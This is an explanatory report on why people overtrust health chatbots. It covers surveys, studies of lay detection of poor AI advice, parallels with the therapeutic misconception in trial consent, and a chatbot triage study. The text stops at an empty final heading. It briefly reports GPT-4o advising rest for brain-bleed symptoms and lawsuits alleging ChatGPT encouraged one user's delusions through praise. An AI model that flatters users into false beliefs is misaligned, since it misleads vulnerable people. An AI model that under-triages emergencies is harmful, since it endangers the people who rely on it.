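# How conversational AI should convey its limits to users prone to overtrust

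## What overtrust in a health chatbot is and who is prone to it

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answer questions that people type or speak in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject, including health. Many of the replies are right, but the wrong ones tend to read just as smoothly, so a person who doesn't already know the answer has little basis for telling them apart. Overtrust means believing a chatbot more than its reliability on the question warrants.

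### How many people ask, and why

About a third of American adults ask chatbots health questions. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 34% said they ever do so. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. A poll in February and March by KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 32% had asked chatbots health questions in the past year. In May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

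Richer and better-educated people are, if anything, more likely to use chatbots for health. Pew Research Center found that 48% of upper-income adults did so, against 28% of lower-income adults, and 44% of college graduates, against 23% of those with no more than a high-school education. KFF's May poll, however, found that about three in ten people at every income level were monthly users. The reasons for use differ sharply by income. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which covers a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults from late 2025, reports that 32% of recent users earning under $24,000 a year turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

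Uninsured adults are also more likely than insured adults to use AI for health, though the difference is mostly in mental health. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that 40% of uninsured adults in KFF's earlier poll had used AI for health, compared with 31% of insured adults. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used it for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, and found no difference for physical health.

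In the West Health survey, 84% of recent users had still seen a health professional, but 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. Some of those visits were presumably unnecessary, but nobody knows how many.

KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for reliable health information, against 18% of those who had not. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025. On each of five topics, including health, between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat, though respondents trusted experts more. Trust was lower in West Health's survey, which offered a neutral middle answer. A third of recent users trusted the information, a third distrusted it, and only 4% trusted it strongly.

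None of these figures measures overtrust. A person who trusts a system that happens to be right has made no mistake, and the surveys don't record how good the answers were.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of literacy

A man who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a sore knee and asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a fortnight. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of some blood pressure tablets, so a sound answer would tell him to check with a pharmacist first.

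His trust is an attitude, the belief that the assistant is competent, honest and well-meaning. The three parts come from a model by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who called them ability, integrity and benevolence. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to health chatbots. His reliance is what he then does at the pharmacy or the medicine cupboard.

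Whether he overtrusts the assistant depends on the question. He may be right to believe it about resting a sore knee but wrong to believe it about ibuprofen, particularly if he never mentioned his blood-pressure tablets. He overrelies on it if he takes the ibuprofen because it wrongly tells him to go ahead, and underrelies on it if it correctly tells him to check first and he takes the ibuprofen without checking. Overreliance can put people in hospital. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites a ChatGPT user who needed treatment for bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on cutting down salt.

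Reliance doesn't simply follow trust, even among professionals. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, gave wrong AI recommendations lower trust scores than right ones. They still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the right ones. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* strongly tended to rely too little on the AI. When their own judgement was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's in only 10% of cases.

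Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information, and numeracy is the part that concerns numbers. The man with the knee needs it to recognise ibuprofen under a brand name, to follow the warning in the leaflet, and to work out that two 200 mg tablets three times a day make 1,200 mg. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems produce answers and where they fail. He needs it to realise that the reply is based on what he typed, that no one has looked at his prescription, and that confident wording doesn't mean anything was checked. A person can have either kind of literacy without the other. A retired nurse, for example, might have plenty of health literacy but no AI literacy.

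### Whether people notice a bad answer

The best-known experiment on this point is reported in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), published in NEJM AI. The details that follow are in the version posted in 2024 as *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*.

Researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health platform, and had a language model answer them. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on their ratings, 56% of the AI answers were high-accuracy and 44% were low-accuracy. The researchers then assembled a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and ran three experiments with 100 people each. Each participant read ten questions, each with one answer.

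In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and did no better than chance. They felt about equally confident when right and when wrong. In the second, 96 people imagined themselves as the patient and rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (share saying yes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
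| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

High-accuracy AI answers were rated more valid, trustworthy and complete than doctors' answers. Low-accuracy AI answers also scored slightly higher than doctors' answers on all three, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The three kinds of answer did not differ reliably on following the advice or seeking care.

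That result is worrying but weaker than the title suggests. "Low accuracy" included answers that the physicians only doubted, such as those rated "maybe" by three graders and "yes" by one. Three of the four graders were also the study's unblinded group, who knew which answers came from the AI and rated those lower. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some answers may therefore have been rated low accuracy because the graders knew their source. The doctors' answers were also a modest standard for comparison, since they were brief forum replies that readers found harder to follow than the AI's.

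The answers came from GPT-3, a 2020 model many generations behind anything people consult in late 2026. Shekar and colleagues expect their finding to carry over to newer models because those still make things up, and it might. Newer models err less often, which makes a given level of trust more reasonable, but their remaining errors may be harder to spot.

No direct replication with a current model seems to exist. The closest study is a survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), which in August 2025 showed 115 people 15 AI-written chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a feverish child. Participants trusted inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale, but between 11% and 36% of them still judged each piece of it to be accurate. That share was highest for a headache with disturbed vision, where a mistake could be serious.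 The task was probably easier than real life, because participants saw three versions of each problem and could compare them. The researchers also decided which advice was accurate without a clinician.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a much smaller study, had results closer to Shekar's. Five physicians gave clearly different ratings to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople liked all three about equally. A sample of ten is too small to settle much. Together, the studies suggest that lay readers catch some errors, perhaps the cruder ones, but miss enough to matter.

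### Acting on the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring behaviour than ratings based on somebody else's medical question do. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 British adults for a randomised trial. Most participants talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models, about a health, career or relationship problem of their own. A control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had done what the chatbot suggested.

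Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The figure was 73% for people who had talked about health. All of them knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers had told them to treat its advice with caution. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. More experienced chatbot users, younger people and religious believers were more likely to follow the advice, while education made no detectable difference.

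The trial measured reliance, and the 75.6% is not a rate of overreliance, because the advice was mostly harmless. A filter caught unsafe replies before anyone saw them, and on review only 0.09% of the model's messages looked potentially harmful. The hobby group's 59.5% also suggests that people say yes to this sort of question rather easily. It is more troubling that people followed weighty advice about as often as trivial advice, and that 62% followed it even on problems of the highest severity. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. However, they did not vary the stakes experimentally, and people were right to follow weighty advice when it was good.

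### Why the label "AI" lowers trust and people follow the advice anyway

There is also solid evidence of the opposite tendency, which is to distrust medical advice because AI was involved. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same four exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, attributed to a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. Readers found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed an AI was involved, even alongside a physician. The effects were small, around 0.3 of a standard deviation, so the ratings under the different labels largely overlapped. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults thought a physician less competent, trustworthy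 and empathic if told that the physician used AI, even for paperwork.

Studies of whether people trust AI too much or too little have varied different things. Shekar's main comparison changed the text and hid the author, while Reis kept the text the same and changed the named author. Sun and colleagues varied both, giving 142 people health information written by professionals or a language model, with labels that were sometimes false. People trusted the model's text more than the professionals', but they trusted any text more when it was labeled as human than when it was labeled as AI. The two effects therefore work in opposite directions when AI text is labeled as AI. Studies of empathy show a similar split. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, AI replies lose some of their advantage when they are labeled as AI.

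People can know they are talking to a chatbot and still follow its advice, as three-quarters of Luettgau's participants did. One reason is that labelling advice as AI-generated has only a small effect. Another is that the people who ask an AI about their health are mostly those who trust it, as the gap between 69% and 18% in KFF's poll suggests, whereas experiments like Reis's also recruit sceptics.

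A label also doesn't help people tell a good answer from a bad one. In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted high-accuracy AI answers less when they were labeled "AI" than when they were labeled "Doctor", while the label made no measurable difference for low-accuracy answers. A useful warning would lower trust in the low-accuracy answers but not in the high-accuracy ones. The experiment had 100 participants, so the contrast could be due to chance, but it illustrates how the same person can overtrust some answers and undertrust others.

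### Three groups with different needs

The label "vulnerable" covers overlapping groups who may rely too much on a chatbot for different reasons: people who have difficulty with reading or numbers, people who know little about AI, and people with no other source of care.

People who have difficulty with reading or numbers may misunderstand a correct answer. The man with the sore knee might read "no more than 1,200 mg a day" and not know how many tablets that is. He needs plain words, the dose in tablets, and a check that he has understood. Explaining how language models work won't help him. Fluent AI text may appeal to such readers because it is easy to follow, but that is a poor guide to its quality. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were the ones laypeople found harder to understand.

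Researchers don't yet know whether people with low health literacy overtrust more than others. Denecke and Gabarron found no link between health literacy and trust, but their 115 participants rated their own health literacy, and only six reported low confidence. Other samples also include few of the people of most concern. In Enock and Margetts's online British survey, 59% of respondents had a degree and 89% called their digital skills good or very good.

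People who know little about AI may read well and still misjudge what they are reading. The man might mistake the reply for a considered opinion on his own case, much as some clinical-trial participants mistake research for care meant to benefit them, an error known as the therapeutic misconception. He needs to hear that the answer did not take his tablets into account. General warnings seem too imprecise for this. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people with lower AI literacy tended to lose more trust without becoming more confident about when to rely on the system.

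Using AI more does not seem to correct overtrust either. KFF found that 69% of monthly users felt able to tell true from false health information from AI, compared with 51% of people who used it occasionally or never. This confidence may come from experience of good answers or from never discovering the bad ones. Heavier users in Luettgau's trial were also more inclined to follow advice, so frequent use is a risky proxy for AI literacy.

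Some people may understand a chatbot and its answers but rely on it because they have no other source of care. KFF found that among AI health users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% gave the cost of a provider as a major reason for using AI, and about a quarter gave the lack of a regular provider. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. That difference can hardly account for reliance on this scale, and lack of money and appointments probably explains more of it. Making these users more doubtful without offering an alternative could leave them worse off. Someone who can't pay for an appointment can't act on "ask your doctor", but a pharmacist who will check their tablets for free might solve the problem that afternoon.

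## What clinical-trial consent research shows about misunderstanding

People who join clinical trials often make a mistake that resembles overtrust in a chatbot, and researchers have studied it for more than forty years. A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers so that doctors can treat future patients better, but many volunteers believe the trial's doctors will give each of them the treatment that suits them best. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named this belief the therapeutic misconception in 1982, after interviewing psychiatric patients who had enrolled in trials.

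### The belief that someone chose the treatment for you

Clinical trials differ from ordinary care in ways patients may not expect. Many trials assign treatments at random (randomisation). Some participants may get a placebo, an inactive copy of the drug, and often neither participants nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment (blinding).

*Therapeutic Misconception*, a Psychiatric News account of a 2021 lecture by Appelbaum, describes one of his interviewees, a 25-year-old woman with a college education who seemed to understand her trial. She explained that it compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder, and that assignment was random. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea, and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She correctly defined "random" as a lottery, but after wondering aloud whether her own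 study used one, she decided that it didn't.

A person can know a fact about a trial without applying it to herself. Bioethicists call applying it "appreciation", and participants often fail to do it. In 1987, Appelbaum's group described 88 participants in psychiatric research. Of these, 60% did not know that assignment was random, half expected staff to adjust their dose to their needs, and 44% did not realise that they might get a placebo. In 2004, Appelbaum and colleagues found the misconception in trials for many conditions, though some researchers had attributed it to psychiatric illness. Participants who discover the truth afterwards can feel deceived, and some have sued.

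### What exactly the mistake is

For 25 years researchers counted therapeutic misconceptions without agreeing on a definition. Sixteen specialists tried to settle on one after a workshop in 2005. In *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007) say that a person has a therapeutic misconception if they do not understand that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalisable knowledge, regardless of whether they might also benefit.

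They then listed five things a participant should understand, and the table pairs each with a mistaken belief. The first two beliefs come from their own draft questions, and the dose example comes from Appelbaum's 1987 paper. The other two come from *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians* (2009). For that study, Wazaify, Khalil and Silverman asked 15 people in hospital waiting rooms in Cairo about imaginary trials and judged that 12 had a misconception.

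| Dimension | What a participant should understand | Example of a mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific purpose | The trial answers questions about a treatment for the sake of future patients | If the treatment doesn't work, the study has failed |
| Study procedures | Some tests serve only the research | Every procedure is there to help me |
| Uncertainty | Doctors often know less about the risks and benefits than they do for standard treatment | "Certainly these studies won't have side effects" |
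| Adherence to protocol | A fixed plan sets the dose, the timing and which other drugs are allowed | The doctor will adjust my dose to suit me |
| Clinician as investigator | The doctor is also studying the treatment | A study doctor gives the same care as any other doctor |

The specialists disagreed about one draft question, which asked whether a study's purpose was to help only the patients in it, only future patients, or both. They all rejected the first answer but split over the other two, because some thought that helping participants could be a legitimate secondary purpose. Doctors also disagree about the purpose of research, which makes it hard to mark patients' answers wrong. Henderson and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of oncologists said the main purpose was to give participants state-of-the-art therapy.

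The definition also excludes exaggerated hopes of benefit, which many earlier studies had counted. Henderson and colleagues argue that a person can understand a trial's purpose and still overestimate the chance that it will help them.

### Mistakes about kind, mistakes about odds, and hope

That argument builds on *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (Horng and Grady, 2003), which describes three hypothetical patients with advanced colon cancer. All three want to join a phase I trial, an early test to find the highest dose of a new drug that people can safely take. Based on similar trials, the investigator estimates a 5% chance of benefit.

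Mark thinks the trial is testing how well the drug will shrink his tumour, and puts his chance of benefit at 30% or more. Susan knows that the trial is looking for a safe dose and that hers might be too low to do anything, but she also says 30%. Thomas knows the trial's purpose and that 5% of participants benefit, and he hopes to be one of them.

Mark has a therapeutic misconception, a mistake about what kind of thing he is joining. Correcting his percentage wouldn't fix that. He needs to hear how the trial differs from treatment, for example that his doctor can't adjust his dose to suit him. Horng and Grady also suggest that someone not involved in his care should ask for his consent.

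Susan's error is therapeutic misestimation, a mistake about the odds. She already knows what the trial is for, so telling her again won't help. She needs the 5% figure, preferably in more than one form and next to the figures for her other options. She should also hear whether a number rests on evidence or nobody has the data yet. Thomas has only therapeutic optimism. Horng and Grady would leave it alone or even encourage it, because hoping for a good outcome doesn't distort his choice.

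They consider a misconception rarely acceptable, because a person who has one is agreeing to something different from what is being offered. They make an exception for some late-stage trials that closely resemble ordinary care. How much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on what the person has to lose. A cellist who thinks a drug carries a 10% risk of hearing loss, when the risk is 90%, has not made a meaningful choice. They suggest that Susan's error may be small enough to accept. That seems generous, since she overestimates her chance of benefit sixfold and benefit is presumably why she is joining.

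Not everybody accepts the three categories. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers treat misestimation as a form of misconception, and that others separate a generally hopeful temperament from "unrealistic optimism", a bias about one particular event that can distort a decision. *Therapeutic Misperceptions in Early-Phase Cancer Trials* proposes a continuum instead. It can be hard to tell whether a patient who says "30%" is estimating or hoping. The categories are still useful for deciding what to say, because a patient who misunderstands the trial's purpose needs an explanation, while one who misestimates the odds needs a corrected number.

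The correct number can also change over time. Heynemann and colleagues report that in phase I cancer trials run through one programme of the US National Cancer Institute, tumours responded in 4.2% of patients between 1974 and 1982 and in 12.2% between 2000 and 2019. A doctor who still quoted the old figure would now understate the chance that a patient's tumour will respond.

### How much trial participants understand

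*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) is the largest summary of the evidence. It pooled 103 studies, covering 135 groups of participants or their parents, and estimated how many people understood each part of what they had agreed to.

| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
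| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| No therapeutic misconception | 62.4% |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% |
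| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

Participants understood their rights best, which resemble rights they have elsewhere, and understood randomisation and placebo least, which have no counterpart in ordinary care. These results are rough averages across very different studies. For example, the average share of participants who understood randomisation could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 63%.

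Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement on any item over 30 years, even after the World Health Organization issued guidelines for trials in the 1990s. Perhaps researchers made too little effort, or trials grew more complicated as fast as explanations improved. Tam and colleagues also allow that understanding may already have been as high as it could get, or that they had too little data to detect a modest gain.

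Participants with less education were less likely to understand that they were in research, what a placebo was, how randomisation worked, or that they could leave the study. Critically ill patients were less likely to understand the nature and benefits of the study or to name a risk. Participants also did worse on several items, including the study's purpose, when they had to answer in their own words, which suggests that multiple-choice questions overstate how much people understand.

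Education made no detectable difference to therapeutic misconception. Other studies have found the misconception more often among less educated people, and differing definitions may explain the conflict. Tam and colleagues define the misconception as not knowing that success is uncertain, which is much narrower than what Henderson and colleagues mean. Mark probably doesn't have the misconception by Tam's definition, because he puts his chance at 30% and so knows the drug may fail, yet he is wrong about the purpose of the whole trial. The 62.4% therefore probably overstates how many people are free of the misconception in the fuller sense. In 2012, Appelbaum and colleagues tested a scale that also covered individualised treatment and the purpose of the study, and about half of the participants showed some kind of misconception.

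Questionnaires can also exaggerate the problem. *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* considers whether people asked about a study's purpose instead give their own reason for joining it. A seriously ill patient who says "to get better" may still know what the researchers want. The bioethicist Scott Kim, quoted in Relias Media's *Therapeutic misconception not well understood*, says that a wish to benefit "doesn't mean they do not know what they're getting into".

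A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), avoided one weakness of this literature by excluding studies that only asked people whether they felt well informed. It found only 14 studies that tested comprehension with a published questionnaire. The share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in another, so no single figure describes participants in general. In an Argentine study of rheumatology patients, 51.4% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but 14.3% scored high when tested. In a Canadian study, 10% said they had been afraid to ask questions. None of the 14 studies measured health literacy directly. Several found that people with more schooling understood more, but one study in Mali and the United States found that literacy made no significant difference.

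Newer work mostly concerns single studies or single countries, and it shows little sign that understanding has improved. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, published in January 2025, covers men invited to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Over 80% understood randomisation, but fewer than 40% answered correctly about whether the treatments were standard or proven to be the best, and only 12% answered correctly about the added risks. Men who declined the trial knew about as much as those who joined. In *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* (2024), only 26.3% of participants in western Ethiopia understood that a malnutrition survey was research. People living through a conflict might well mistake a nutrition team's visit for aid. *Informed consent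 in cancer clinical drug trials in China* (2023) reports that both misconception and misestimation were common there. In one survey it covers, 55.9% of 170 participants said that their doctors had offered no alternative to the trial.

### The same errors in a chatbot user

The man with high blood pressure who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen could make either of the mistakes Horng and Grady describe, or neither.

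If he thinks "it examined my case", he has something like Mark's misconception. The mistake is easy to make. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (2025) points out that a single chat can find information, summarise it, hold a conversation and give personal advice, and that the conversational style can create a false sense that a professional is present. Telling him that chatbots are sometimes wrong won't correct this misconception.

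He might instead know that the chatbot has only what he typed, and think "it is right nine times in ten". This is a misestimation if the figure is too high for his question. It could be about right for sore knees and far too high for drug interactions. He needs a figure for questions like his, and often nobody has one. Horng and Grady's advice to separate known odds from missing data applies here. The lesson of the phase I figures also applies, because companies replace their models every few months and an error rate measured last year may describe a system nobody uses any more.

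If he thinks only "I hope it helps", there is nothing to correct. A stern warning would discourage him without teaching him anything.

He could also repeat the 25-year-old woman's error by agreeing that AI makes mistakes but not doubting the answer he is reading. This may be the most useful parallel, because a general warning encourages that response. Horng and Grady add that misconceptions are more likely among patients with few other treatment options, who resemble chatbot users with nobody else to ask.

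Nobody seems to have measured how common each error is among people who ask chatbots about their health. Surveys of trust can't show it, since Mark, Susan and Thomas might all say they trust their doctors "a fair amount".

### The case that chatbot users have a therapeutic misconception

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon were early to apply the idea to mental health chatbots, in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (2023). They invent a patient called Jane, who has lost her job and can no longer afford weekly therapy. Her therapist suggests a $10-a-month chatbot that tracks her mood, offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and alerts the therapist if she gets worse. Jane likes the chatbot and confides in it. Some months later, she tells it she is having suicidal thoughts. It offers exercises, reading and helpline numbers, and it notifies the therapist, who calls. Jane is disappointed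 that the chatbot couldn't give her the care she needed.

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon conclude that Jane had a therapeutic misconception, which for chatbots they define as underestimating the system's restrictions and overestimating its ability to give therapeutic support. This definition covers both Susan's and Mark's kinds of error. Jane may have thought the chatbot could replace a therapist, or she may have known it was less than that but expected it to do better than it did. Her story fits both readings, and her therapist would need to explain something different in each case.

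They see four ways for the misconception to arise. The first is marketing. The website for Woebot, a chatbot for low mood and anxiety, said it should not replace clinical care, but also stressed that traditional care "is not always there when it's needed". *Waiting for a digital therapist* (2023) quotes another line from the site, about having no appointments or waiting rooms, which invites comparison with a therapist rather than a self-help book. Appelbaum made a similar complaint about trials with acronyms such as MIRACL and BEST.

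The second is the bond that users form with a chatbot. Some Woebot users described it as "a real person that showed concern", although it reminded them that it wasn't one. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites evidence that some people perceive a chatbot as human even when it is clearly labelled. Experts who tried two mental health chatbots for *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found the care superficial and generic, so users can feel they are getting more personal attention than they are.

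The other two routes are less convincing. The first is biased training data, which may lead a chatbot to give poor advice to people from minority groups. The second is a false sense of self-sufficiency, which may distract users from the lack of proper care around them. Both could do harm, but a person can get biased advice without misunderstanding what a chatbot is.

Their strongest example, which they mention more briefly, is confidentiality. Users may expect the confidentiality a therapist owes them, but the company behind a wellness app often has no such duty. These users misunderstand the kind of relationship they are in, and making the chatbot more accurate would not correct that.

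### Later work for and against

Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *Fatal deception*, extends the argument to general-purpose chatbots, relying on seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in California in 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to psychosis, suicide or other serious harm. No court had ruled on the allegations when the article appeared, and seven lawsuits can't show how often such harm occurs. Several of the users had not gone to ChatGPT for care. One began with schoolwork, and another came to believe, allegedly with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. This may be overtrust of the most dangerous sort, but believing a chatbot's praise isn't the same as mistaking it for a therapist. If the term covers his case, it covers almost any misplaced trust and no longer helps identify what to correct.

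*Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* (2026) offers better evidence. Some students in that study reasoned that AI could offer therapy like a professional's because it could "generate more suitable advice". *TherapyProbe* (2026) connects the misconception with emotional attachment, and cites a study in which 18 of 24 users of Woebot and Wysa, a similar product, reported a bond with the chatbot. Attachment alone is weak evidence of the misconception, since people can be fond of a chatbot and still know what it is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (August 2026) found only two articles that mentioned the misconception.

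No one appears to have rejected the analogy outright, but two recent studies count against assuming that users are generally deluded. The Reddit posts analysed in *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) include some by people who name AI's limits themselves, such as its poor memory, and who use it between sessions with a human therapist, though people who post about their chatbot use probably think about it more than most users do. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* (October 2026) raises the possibility that general-purpose models repeatedly do some of what therapists do, such as naming an emotion, putting it in context and inviting reflection. If so, users are right to expect that much, and are mistaken only if they also expect the rest of what a therapist does, such as noticing when they stop writing.

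### Where the analogy fails

A trial is not designed for the participant's benefit, whereas an assistant is offered as help. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes technology companies launching platforms specifically for health consultation. Users of these platforms are right to think the product is meant to help them. Henderson's definition therefore can't be applied directly, because it centers on the fact that a trial exists for someone else's sake, and assistants have no close equivalent. The nearest is the company's commercial interest in users' data and attention, which people may well overlook. For most health questions, though, the important mistakes are about what the assistant knows and how often it is right.

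Unlike chats, trials also have a moment of consent, when someone explains the study and the patient can ask questions. An ethics committee has usually reviewed the consent form. In *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure* (2025), Anvari and Wehbe note that chatbot therapy often lacks even a clear structure for what information the system collects and how it may be reused. According to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány et al., 2025), general-purpose chatbots also escape the rules for medical software because their makers don't market them as medical products.

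Good consent in a clinical trial continues after the signature, and the American Medical Association's *When your clinical trial patient has the wrong idea* describes it as "a continuous discussion". Tam and colleagues found that the longer researchers waited before testing people, the fewer could name a risk. A user who saw a chatbot's warning only once, when opening an account, will presumably remember it less well by the time they ask about a sore knee.

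People also use chatbots repeatedly and without supervision, whereas trial staff see participants regularly and watch for side effects, which gives them a chance to notice misunderstandings. Dohnány et al. argue that over many conversations a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other, strengthening false beliefs and deepening isolation. Their evidence comes from clinical experience and simulations, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does. Trial research offers little evidence about this process because it mostly tests what people understood about a single decision.

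A chatbot can often tailor its help where a trial investigator can't. An investigator who thinks Mark's dose is too low can't raise it, because the protocol forbids it. A chatbot often fails to tailor its answer only because it lacks information, and it can ask the man with the sore knee what tablets he takes.

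## Finding out what the user has left out and what they can do

An assistant can't tell the man with the sore knee what its answer leaves out unless it detects that he never said whether he takes blood pressure tablets. According to *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), models often fail to detect missing facts about a patient and give a generic answer or a list of possibilities with several caveats.

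### What people told three chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK could handle a medical problem with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best of five levels of care for each, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

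Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
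| Model mentioned one while chatting with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but their users did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one. Chatbot users chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

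Communication broke down in two places, the first being what users told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user added more later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with a gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The participants had a written case to work from. Real patients know where it hurts, but they have to work out for themselves which of their symptoms and circumstances are relevant.

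The second breakdown came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The share of cases with a relevant condition fell from about 95% with the full scenario to about 69% in the chat, and then to under 35% in the final answers, so the second loss was at least as large as the first. Better questions could recover some of the first loss, but they won't help users who see the right answer and don't choose it.

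In two chats about a case of bleeding around the brain, users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first user to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency. The advice to lie down was a serious error, because the first user's symptoms were already alarming enough to call for emergency care. But only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. The first user may not have known that this mattered, and GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began.

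The usual tests of medical chatbots would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also reran the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did, and they did well in different scenarios than people did. Their results on dispositions only weakly predicted the human results.

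### Whether newer models do better

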